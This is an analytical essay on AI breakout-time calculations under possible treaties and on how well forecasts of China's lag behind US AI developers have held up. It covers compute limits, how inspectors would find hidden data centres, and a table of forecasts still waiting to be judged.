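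The most likely motive for the travel rules is fear of losing people and technology. Officials had become more worried after Meta bought the Chinese AI company Manus for $2 billion, a deal they forced Meta to undo. Researchers are also still publishing, and Moonshot released a detailed technical account of K3.1 Pro in October. But the rules would make a secret project easier to staff, since the government now has a list of the people it would need and some control over where they go.

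*China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that China's commerce ministry and leading companies had discussed restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, including open-weight and unreleased ones. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) suggests that officials wanted the kind of control the US government has over models such as Claude Mythos. At a conference in Shanghai later that month, the heads of Chinese AI companies reported no pressure to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in November.

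Treating these three signs as independent evidence would be a mistake, because all three could result from worsening relations with the United States, which give officials reasons to ration chips, keep researchers at home and restrict exports even without a secret project. Suppose an analyst starts with a 5 percent chance that a secret project exists and thinks each sign is three times as likely if it does. If the signs are independent, the chance rises to 59 percent. If they share a cause, they count as roughly one sign, and the chance rises only to 14 percent.

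A Chinese analyst could make the same mistake about the United States. Anthropic and OpenAI are holding back their most powerful models, partly for safety reasons, and the American energy secretary has called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". The analyst could easily take these as signs that a secret national project was starting.

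## Breakout calculations for AI, worked through

Nuclear analysts could tell ministers how many months Iran would need for breakout because they knew what Iran had and roughly how fast its plants worked. Published calculations for AI cover narrower questions, such as how strict a treaty would have to be or how much compute one government could gather.

### A breakout time as a treaty limit

The LessWrong proposal for an AI breakout time, from September 2026, copies the design of the 2015 Iran deal, which limited uranium and centrifuges without banning enrichment. It would permit AI models only up to a level from which a skilled, well-funded team would need at least two to three years to build a dangerous AI. Under the proposal, an AI is dangerous if it can improve itself without human help or could help somebody carry out a biological attack.

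Negotiators could lengthen the breakout time by permitting either weaker models or fewer chips. For example, the author suggests that a pause permitting GPT-6 and a certain number of chips might have the same breakout time as one permitting Claude Fable 5 and twice as many chips. The formula for training time shows how this exchange works. If getting from the permitted model to the dangerous one takes C operations, and each chip performs s operations a second, a breakout time of T seconds requires a limit of

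$$N = \frac{C}{s\,T}$$

chips. If C is 10²⁷, a two-year breakout time allows a rival about 40,000 H100e. If the treaty permits a better model that leaves only a tenth of the work to do, the limit falls to 4,000.

The formula treats the remaining work as a fixed quantity, like the work of enriching a kilogram of uranium. The author's main caveat is that AI progress speeds up further progress, so going from 80 to 100 percent of the way to a dangerous model takes less time than going from 60 to 80.

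Gan's economic model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) shows how large this effect could be. In the model, a developer at full speed takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The first half of that capability range takes about 15 months and the second half about three. A treaty that permitted models halfway up the range would therefore leave a breakout time of about three months, rather than the nine that steady progress would give. Gan assumes that research becomes ten times as productive over the period and describes the numbers as a scenario, so they only illustrate the problem.

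The breakout-time proposal also has a problem with its starting point. Its author thinks AI is only one or two years from improving itself unaided, so a breakout time of two to three years would require reversing some of the progress already made. The author suggests destroying the weights of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1, but accepts that this cannot move the starting point back beyond the best open-weight model. Moonshot has since published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is about as good as Fable 5.1 on the Progress Index. Destroying Fable 5.1 would therefore achieve much less now, and negotiators would have to get most of the extra time from limits on chips.

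Those limits would have to tighten whenever training methods improved. The proposal would ban research on algorithmic efficiency and lower the permitted level if a better method leaked. Limiting each company's chips wouldn't be enough, because a government that decided to cheat could immediately pool the chips of many companies.

The draft treaty in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) is much stricter. It aims to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by prohibiting any training run above 10²⁴ operations and covering any cluster of at least 16 H100e. At 40 percent utilisation, a cluster just below that size would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, which is the breakout time implied by the two limits. But a hundred such clusters working together would need only 18 days, so the limits depend on stopping people from linking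 small clusters.

### How much compute one government could gather

In July 2025 Berg and Ho estimated that an American national project could carry out a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027. That would be around 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's run and 500 times as large as any run before their estimate.

They reached this estimate in two ways. The first assumes that the government spends the same share of national income on the project as it spent on the Apollo programme at its peak, about $244 billion a year, for three years. After allowing for better chips and costs other than hardware, they calculate that a 100-day run would perform 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. The second extrapolates Nvidia's sales and assumes that the project takes over most of the AI chips in the United States, which gives 27 million H100e and about 3 × 10²⁹ operations.

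That many chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho thought the government could supply this, since power companies were already planning 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity for 2027. They expected chips to be the tighter limit. A war over Taiwan might prompt the government to start the project, but it could also cut off the supply of chips.

This is an estimate of capacity and is not tied to a milestone. It gives a Chinese analyst an idea of the most the United States could do, but not of what it will do. Berg and Ho assumed ample money and political support, and did not predict that the project would happen. American companies have also found ways to improve their models without such large runs. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be 2,000 times the limit that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed under.

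With 27 million H100e, a training run of 10²⁷ operations would take just over a day, so the run itself adds little to the total time. But Berg and Ho point out that a developer has to run experiments at intermediate sizes before a very large run, and that some of these have to be done one after another. Dividing operations by chips leaves out the time these experiments take. GPT-4.5 took more time and human effort than expected, perhaps partly because of such experiments.

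### Knowing when to sabotage a rival

The deterrence plan of Hendrycks and colleagues depends on timing even more than a treaty does. The sabotage they describe ranges from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. A government that attacks too early may start a war over a project that was still years from success. If it waits until its rival has finished training, copies of the weights may already be stored in several places.

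Critics of the plan have mostly asked whether anyone would believe a threat to attack a nuclear power's data centres, since doing so is so dangerous. But a government willing to attack would also need to know when. Generous, Cook and Pruet expect countries to hide the breakthroughs that matter most, which would leave a saboteur with little evidence for deciding when to act. Gan points out that if two countries pause while their stocks of chips keep growing, the gap between their models stays the same but the weaker country would need less time to close it, a change that a saboteur who watched only the models would miss.

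The decision to attack would be hard even with good intelligence. An attack on chip factories delays a rival most before the rival has its chips, when there is the least evidence that its project is dangerous. By the time the evidence is convincing, most of the chips it needs may already be running.

A government could instead announce a trigger that it can observe, such as any cluster above a certain size. It would then not have to estimate a date, and the rival would know the limit. But cluster size is a poor guide to how capable a cluster's models are, so a trigger low enough to be safe would also catch many ordinary commercial data centres. The plan probably needs either much better information about rivals' research than anyone has shown they can get, or an agreement to share some of it.

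### An estimate for an invented rival

The rival with 200,000 H100e needs 145 days for a run of 10²⁷ operations. Suppose an analyst could be wrong about the number of chips by a factor of two either way, and about the operations by a factor of ten.

The first range is slightly wider than ChinaTalk's range for China's total. The second range is not especially pessimistic, because at the central rate of algorithmic progress, an estimate of the required operations becomes ten times too high in about 15 months. The analyst may also be unsure how good the model has to be.

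| Chips (H100e) | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁷ operations | 10²⁸ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | 7 days | 72 days | 2 years |
| 200,000 | 14 days | 145 days | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years |

The estimates range from a week to about 400 times as long, or eight years. For Iran in mid-2020, the range was three to six months, which a minister could plan around. A week and eight years would require quite different preparations.

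Both inputs are unlikely to be at their extremes at once. If each range has a 90 percent chance of containing the true value, and the errors are independent and symmetric on a logarithmic scale, the 90 percent range for the result is about 13 days to 4.4 years. A perfect count of the chips would narrow this only to between 14 days and 4 years, while knowing the required operations exactly would narrow it to between 72 and 289 days, which is nearly as good as the Iranian estimate. An intelligence agency that can afford one more source should therefore probably recruit someone who knows the rival's training methods rather than pay for another count of chips.

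The long times in the table are also misleading, because no sensible developer would start an eight-year run. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) estimates the longest run worth doing. If a developer can get more from each day of training by starting later, with better chips, better methods and more money, there is a point beyond which an earlier start produces a worse model. That point is one divided by the combined growth rate. The paper takes yearly growth of 1.37 times for the computing power a dollar buys, 3 times for efficiency and 3.5 times for spending, which gives

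$$\frac{1}{\ln 1.37 + \ln 3 + \ln 3.5} \approx 0.375 \text{ years}$$

or about four and a half months. The invented rival's 145-day run is already slightly over the limit.

A rival facing the eight-year run would do better to wait for more efficient methods. At the central rate of progress, waiting would cut the upper end of the range to about two years. But during a pause that slowed research, waiting would gain much less, and the paper puts the longest sensible run at 740 days. The upper end of an AI breakout estimate therefore depends on whether everyone else is still making progress.

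These figures also leave out the experiments before a run and the chance that the rival steals a model instead.

### Warning time

A breakout time is useful for planning if it is longer than the time other countries need to notice and do something. If detection takes D months, the response takes ℓ months and the breakout takes T, then the warning is sufficient when

$$D + \ell < T$$

For Iran, the deal set T at about 12 months, and Heinonen expected confirming a violation to take at least three of those months. For AI, all three quantities are uncertain.

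Gan models T for a country six months behind a leader that has stopped. The follower closes part of the gap through its own research and part by picking up the leader's methods. The second source dries up as the follower gets closer, because there is less left to learn. At constant speed the follower catches up after

$$T = \frac{\ln(1+u)}{\delta}$$

months, where δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month and u is the ratio of copying to own research when the leader stops. If copying closes about 13 percent of the gap a month and starts out 3.9 times as important as own research, catching up takes 12 months. A follower that had kept the same pace entirely through its own research would take six. Finding out how far China relies on American models would therefore change the estimate a lot, even if the measured lag stayed the same.

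In Gan's main scenario, compute doubles every six months during the pause, and the catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two. An inspection system that takes ten months to find a violation would be fast enough at the start but too slow a year later. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, the catch-up time would be only 4.4 months even at the start. The Iran deal avoided this problem by limiting centrifuges. An AI agreement could slow the fall in catch-up time by limiting the growth of compute, though not everyone wants that, since compute also helps with safety research.

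Gan counts a breakout as successful once the cheat overtakes the frozen leader. In the same scenario, a leader that never noticed the cheating and restarted on schedule after 36 months would still be the first to build AI better than any human scientist. Whether 12 months of warning is enough therefore depends on how much damage the cheat could do with a temporary lead.

What inspectors would need to detect depends on how a rival cheats. A secret data centre takes a long time to build, so inspectors may have years to find it. On Berg and Ho's assumptions about power, 200,000 H100s would need about 280 megawatts, which is hard to hide. But a rival willing to wait could use a smaller site. Spreading a run of 10²⁷ operations over 740 days would require only about 39,000 chips and 55 megawatts. A longer breakout time therefore gives inspectors more time to search, but also allows a smaller site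 that is harder to find.

Hidden sites will probably get harder to find, according to *How to Catch a GPU*. Better algorithms lower the amount of compute that a treaty can safely permit. Better chips let a rival fit the same compute into smaller buildings, and training methods that need less communication between sites let it spread that compute over more scattered ones. More exotic hiding places are less worrying. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a state could train on 100,000 H100e under the sea, but that this would be very expensive and others would have a good chance of noticing during construction.

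A rival could also misuse known data centres, in which case there may be no construction to see. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors look for implausible explanations, such as an AI company's claim that it spent $1 billion of compute on weather simulations. Without inspectors, the best clue might be a shortage of compute for ordinary users. Chinese users would notice quickly if most of the country's chips stopped serving them, but they might not notice the loss of 5 percent.

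The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, has tried to estimate how much compute a cheat could hide. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the group's proposal, Plan A, which would delay superintelligence until 2040. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, cites a colleague's median estimate that a competent secret Chinese project could divert roughly 0.5 percent of the world's compute. That share of the chips sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 would be about 100,000 H100e, enough for a run of 10²⁷ operations in just under ten months.

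The same author puts the risk of a secret project overtaking the deal, or coming close enough to force the other side to react, at around 20 percent. The author considers this a smaller risk than the deal collapsing or decaying in its first ten years, which a co-author puts at about 50 percent. Much depends on how well the parties guard their methods. If they published all training code and algorithms, secret projects could use an estimated 38 percent of the permitted progress, compared with 7 percent under strict secrecy. These figures are the judgements of a few people on one team, but they separate the chips a cheat could hide from the knowledge it could pick up.

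In the LessWrong discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a commenter objected that researchers might publish an algorithm so efficient that it would need only modest hardware. Another replied that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. If the first commenter is right, C could fall so far that no feasible limit on chips would leave time for a response. Nobody can rule out that possibility, which is a good reason to monitor research as well as data centres.

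Responding takes time too. A country's quickest response to cheating is probably to restart its own research, which works only while it is still ahead and revives the race the agreement was meant to stop. Foreign providers could cut off rented chips within days, but the rival would still have the chips it owns. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could deter and detect violations even if some countries never joined. Without an agreement, governments would have to rely on their own intelligence. Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* recommends that American agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute independently.

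A system can deter cheating without giving reliable warning of it. With the payoffs in Gan's main example, a 32 percent chance of catching a cheat in time is enough to make cheating unprofitable at the start of the pause. But a government that cheated would still succeed 68 percent of the time. That may be acceptable in a trade agreement, but it is much less so if the result could be a catastrophe or if the other government thinks it is about to lose anyway.

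### When a rough bound is enough

A very uncertain estimate can still rule things out. A country with 1,000 H100e would need about 79 years for a run of 10²⁷ operations. Even with twice as many chips and a tenth of the operations, the run would take about four years. An analyst can say with some confidence that this country won't train such a model next year, though it might well download one.

Comparisons are also useful when the required compute is uncertain. Taking away half of a rival's chips doubles the length of a training run, whether the run needs 10²⁶ operations or 10²⁸. An official choosing between two export rules can therefore compare how much training capacity each would remove without knowing when the rival will reach any milestone.

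Negotiators can base a treaty limit on the worst case, but the limit may then be much stricter than necessary. Suppose detection and response together take six months. To be sure of that much warning even if the dangerous model takes only 10²⁶ operations, negotiators would have to hold each side to about 16,000 H100e, or 8,000 if inspectors might miss half the chips. If they knew the model needed 10²⁷ operations, they could allow ten times as many.

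## How forecasts of China's AI progress have fared

Most public predictions about China's AI are much less precise than a breakout calculation. Someone says in an interview or policy paper that China is two years or six months behind, usually without naming a model or a test. Many of these claims can still be checked roughly against the lags Epoch AI has measured since 2023, which average seven months and range from four to 14.

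### "Two to three years behind"

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, shortly after the United States restricted chip exports to China. Chow (2026) recalls in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that some experts then put the American lead at three years or more. On that estimate, no Chinese company would have matched ChatGPT before late 2025. But in December 2024, DeepSeek's V3 rivalled American chatbots that were much better than the original ChatGPT.

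Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, told senators in February 2021 that the United States was one or two years ahead of China in AI, according to the South China Morning Post's *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt stresses ‘urgency’ in countering China on artificial intelligence*. After a later visit to China, he told TIME that the country was two to three years behind. Analytics India Magazine's *US is Two to Three Years Ahead of China in AI* reported that he gave the same figure in May 2024, citing chip shortages and sanctions.

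That estimate was far too long. In January 2025 DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's o1-preview, which was better at reasoning than any model American companies were selling in May 2024. China therefore took about eight months to reach the American level of May 2024, at least in reasoning.

Schmidt changed his mind before R1 came out. In a Bloomberg interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*, he said that he had been wrong and that new Chinese models such as Alibaba's Qwen had caught up or come very close. By 18 November 2024 he was telling a Harvard audience that the United States was falling behind. *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Says U.S. Trails China in AI Development* (Mao and Patel, 2024) reports that he pointed to China's electricity supply and subsidies, and said that restricting its hardware had "worked for a while".

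This estimate was wrong in the other direction, because OpenAI had been selling o1-preview for two months and no Chinese company had released a model that matched it. Schmidt's estimate had changed by at least two years in six months, whereas the lag Epoch measures has varied by only ten months since 2023.

### Chip controls and a wider gap

Other forecasters expected the shortage of chips to hurt China more over time. In October 2024, *The US-China AI Gap Widens in 2026* (Xu 2024) predicted that the gap would widen and that Nvidia's new Blackwell chips would turn the "chip war" into a "cloud war". Xu was right about the cloud, since rented chips are now the largest item in ChinaTalk's count of China's compute. But the gap between released models does not seem to have widened in 2026. CAISI estimated it at about eight months in April, and it was probably three to five months in early December.

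In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek had a third to a half as many chips as a major American AI company, and expected export controls to widen that gap greatly. That forecast was probably right. A year later, Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen team, put American computing resources at 10 to 100 times China's, according to OODA Loop's *China AI has less than 20% chance to exceed US*.

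Amodei was less accurate about how the chips would affect models. He thought several companies could make good reasoning models only because reinforcement learning was still cheap, and that this would "rapidly cease to be true" as everyone spent more on it. Nearly two years later, Chinese companies still make reasoning models that are only months behind the frontier.

The same pattern appears in a forecast by the Institute for Progress that the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China, assuming no chip exports or smuggling. Epoch later estimated that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia, which implies a ratio above 25, so the forecast of production looks accurate. But it was a poor guide to how much compute Chinese companies could use, because they also had smuggled and rented chips.

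Amodei's largest prediction is still open. He expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. He predicted that if China could not get that many chips, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while. ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million H100 equivalents suggests that China as a whole has enough, but no single Chinese company has close to that many.

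The controls may still have set China back by several months. Nobody can observe what would have happened without them, so none of this shows that they failed.

### The "AI 2027" forecast

AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, has held up better so far. The group's *Why America Wins* explains why it expected China to remain three to six months behind through 2028. The group estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15 percent, and expected those shares to stay roughly the same through 2027. It also assumed that China would begin pooling its chips in 2026, until a single national project held 10 percent of the world's compute, compared with 15 to 20 percent for the leading American company.

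The current lag of three to five months is inside the predicted range. The forecast of China's share looks reasonable too. ChinaTalk's total is about 14 percent of the roughly 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025, or 9 percent without the chips that China rents abroad.

However, there is no sign of the merger into a national project that AI Futures Project forecast. The group put DeepSeek's share of the world's compute at barely 1 percent and argued that progress depends on how much compute a single project can use. On that reasoning, China should have fallen further behind without a merger. The group may have got the lag right because it also expected companies to keep picking up one another's methods, and that effect may have been stronger than it thought.

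The more dramatic predictions are not due yet. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarizes a scenario in which China "wakes up" around early 2027 and steals the weights of the leading American AI, and superintelligence arrives by early 2028.

### From a comfortable lead to Kimi K3

Chinese researchers began 2026 divided about their prospects. At a Beijing summit on 10 January, Lin gave a Chinese company less than a 20 percent chance of overtaking the American leaders within three to five years. Yao Shunyu of Tencent was more hopeful and expected Chinese teams to catch up quickly once someone had shown that a method worked, as they had with electric cars (Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*). Tang Jie of Zhipu (Z.ai) warned that the gap might actually be widening, because American companies had many unreleased models (eWeek's *China’s AI Industry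 Confronts Compute Gap With US*). His warning is consistent with later reports about what Anthropic and OpenAI are holding back, but outsiders still can't measure that gap.

American observers were fairly relaxed in the spring. Chan told Congress in April that the best Chinese models were "several months or more" behind. In May, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argued that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it stopped chip smuggling, closed off foreign data centres and curbed distillation. Otherwise, Chinese models would be only a few months behind. Anthropic thought it highly likely that people would look back on 2026 as the year of America's "breakaway opportunity".

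Moonshot launched Kimi K3 two months later. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* said American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates of a six-to-twelve-month lead, and suggested that this lead might have collapsed. Chow wrote that the lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks for the first time, but he also quoted Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who didn't think anybody really knew what was going on. In NDTV's *Chinese AI innovations like Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Max*, the technology executive Srinivas Padmanabhuni said the open-source gap was shrinking exponentially, from ten months to four, and would soon close.

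A gap that shrinks exponentially never reaches zero, though. A fall from ten months to four is a 60 percent cut, and another cut of the same size would leave 1.6 months. Chinese developers could not eliminate the gap just by copying the leader faster.

Fedasiuk's caution was the most accurate of these reactions. Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third in the world in July, but by mid-September it was ninth, behind new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Axios had noted that the American companies were building systems that could restore some of their lead, but also that China could close the gap quickly, as Moonshot showed in October with K3.1 Pro.

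### Sullivan's six months

On 5 October the former national security adviser Jake Sullivan put the American lead at about six months and credited it largely to chips, according to the Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Ylli Bajraktari, who runs a think tank on American technological competitiveness, agreed that the United States was ahead but called the race increasingly "neck and neck".

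Sullivan's estimate was reasonable when he made it. On the Progress Index, K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot released its weights in late July. If no better Chinese model appeared in the meantime, the lag had grown to about five and a half months by the time he spoke. Eighteen days later, Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro, and the lag fell to 52 days.

Sullivan's figures for chips are harder to accept. He said China makes about 4 percent as many chips as Nvidia, but smuggling and remote access raise its effective share to nearly 40 percent. ChinaTalk's median estimates put smuggled and rented chips together at about 1.6 times China's domestic production, which would raise the share from 4 percent to only about 10 percent. Sullivan may have been using a different measure, but forecasters should not assume that a sensible estimate of the lag was based on a sound count of chips.

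### The forecasts of a delay in 2027

By late November, people were instead predicting that China would fall further behind. Unnamed people cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) said Moonshot's major releases could come a year or more apart without overseas computing power. Z.ai still hoped to release its overdue GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, but one source thought the new chip rule could delay it into 2027.

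The Moonshot forecast is unusually easy to check. K3 came out on 16 July 2026, so the usual six-month gap would put its successor in mid-January 2027, and a one-year gap would put it in mid-July. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, similarly expects Kimi K4 around the middle of 2027 if the access disappears. K3.1 Pro should not count as the next major release because it uses the same basic model as K3.

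A January release of K4 would not necessarily make the forecast wrong, because the forecast applies only if Moonshot loses all its foreign compute. Early signs suggest that Chinese companies are losing some of theirs. The Business Times reported that Asian data centres were approaching American customers to replace Chinese demand, and that the hourly rent for an Nvidia B300 had fallen 7 percent since the end of October.

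The next day, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned of a lag of up to nine months, citing export controls and the crackdown on distillation. That is plausible, since K3.1 Pro was already 93 days behind on 3 December. If no Chinese company released anything better, the lag would reach nine months in early June 2027 and exceed ten by mid-July. A successful GLM-5.5 release in March would stop the lag at about seven months. But "up to nine months" is hard to prove wrong, because any shorter lag also fits.

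### What governments have said publicly

In 1949 American intelligence agencies secretly estimated the earliest and most probable dates for the Soviet bomb. Their public statements about China's AI are much less specific. In their March 2025 annual threat assessment, they judged that China almost certainly had a strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. That date is China's target, and the assessment includes no estimate of when a Chinese model will reach any particular capability.

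Other official documents are little better for this purpose. In a March 2026 paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Luong wrote that both countries had several organisations competing near the frontier of AI capabilities, which would be true whether China lagged by one month or ten. The most specific official figure is CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag for DeepSeek's V4, but CAISI is a testing centre and was measuring an existing model, not forecasting.

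Private analysts publish precise forecasts more readily than governments do. Recorded Future (2025), a threat intelligence company, estimated in May of that year that Chinese generative AI was three to six months behind American systems. It also judged that China was unlikely to take a lasting lead over the United States on the timeline Beijing wants, though Chinese models might outperform American ones at times. Governments may well have classified forecasts that are just as precise, but outsiders cannot check how accurate they have been.

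### Forecasts that are still open

Several of the more useful predictions have yet to come due:

| Forecast | Made in | When it can be judged |
|---|---|---|
| A Moonshot model matches Claude Mythos Preview, on scaling01's trend | July 2026 | 23 December 2026 |
| GLM-5.5 slips into 2027 | November 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Moonshot's major releases are a year or more apart | November 2026 | Mid-July 2027 |
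| Only the US and its allies have AI smarter than almost all humans, if China lacks chips (Amodei) | January 2025 | End of 2027 |
| China stays three to six months behind (AI Futures Project) | 2025 | End of 2028 |
| The US leads by 12 to 24 months if it closes the loopholes (Anthropic) | May 2026 | 2028 |
| Less than a 20 percent chance that a Chinese company overtakes the leaders (Lin) | January 2026 | 2029 to 2031 |

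Some of these forecasts will be hard to score even then. If the American lead is eight months in 2028, Anthropic could reasonably argue that the government had closed only some of the loopholes. Lin's forecast is a probability, so a Chinese success would count against it without proving it wrong.

### Compute or released models

The sample is too small to show whether forecasts based on compute did better than forecasts based on released models. Fewer than ten of the predictions above can be checked, several come from the same people, and most concern the same few Chinese models. Bold predictions also attract more attention, so the record probably makes both methods look worse than they are.

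Forecasters who reasoned from chips mostly overestimated the American lead, with AI Futures Project as the main exception. They tended to underestimate what Chinese companies could do with smuggled chips, rented chips and other people's methods. Forecasters who reacted to new models tended to underestimate the lead, because they made their judgements just after a Chinese release, when the lead is smallest.

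Extrapolating a longer trend reduces that second error. scaling01 counts only one or two changes in the trend of AI progress in about five years. The first came when reasoning models arrived in 2024, and the second, which is more doubtful, came when models became much better at working as agents in late 2025. An even simpler method, always forecasting a lag of seven months, would have been within a factor of two of every lag Epoch has measured since 2023. This is partly hindsight, because nobody knew in 2023 that the lag would average seven months, but the method would have been more accurate than both of Schmidt's estimates from 2024.
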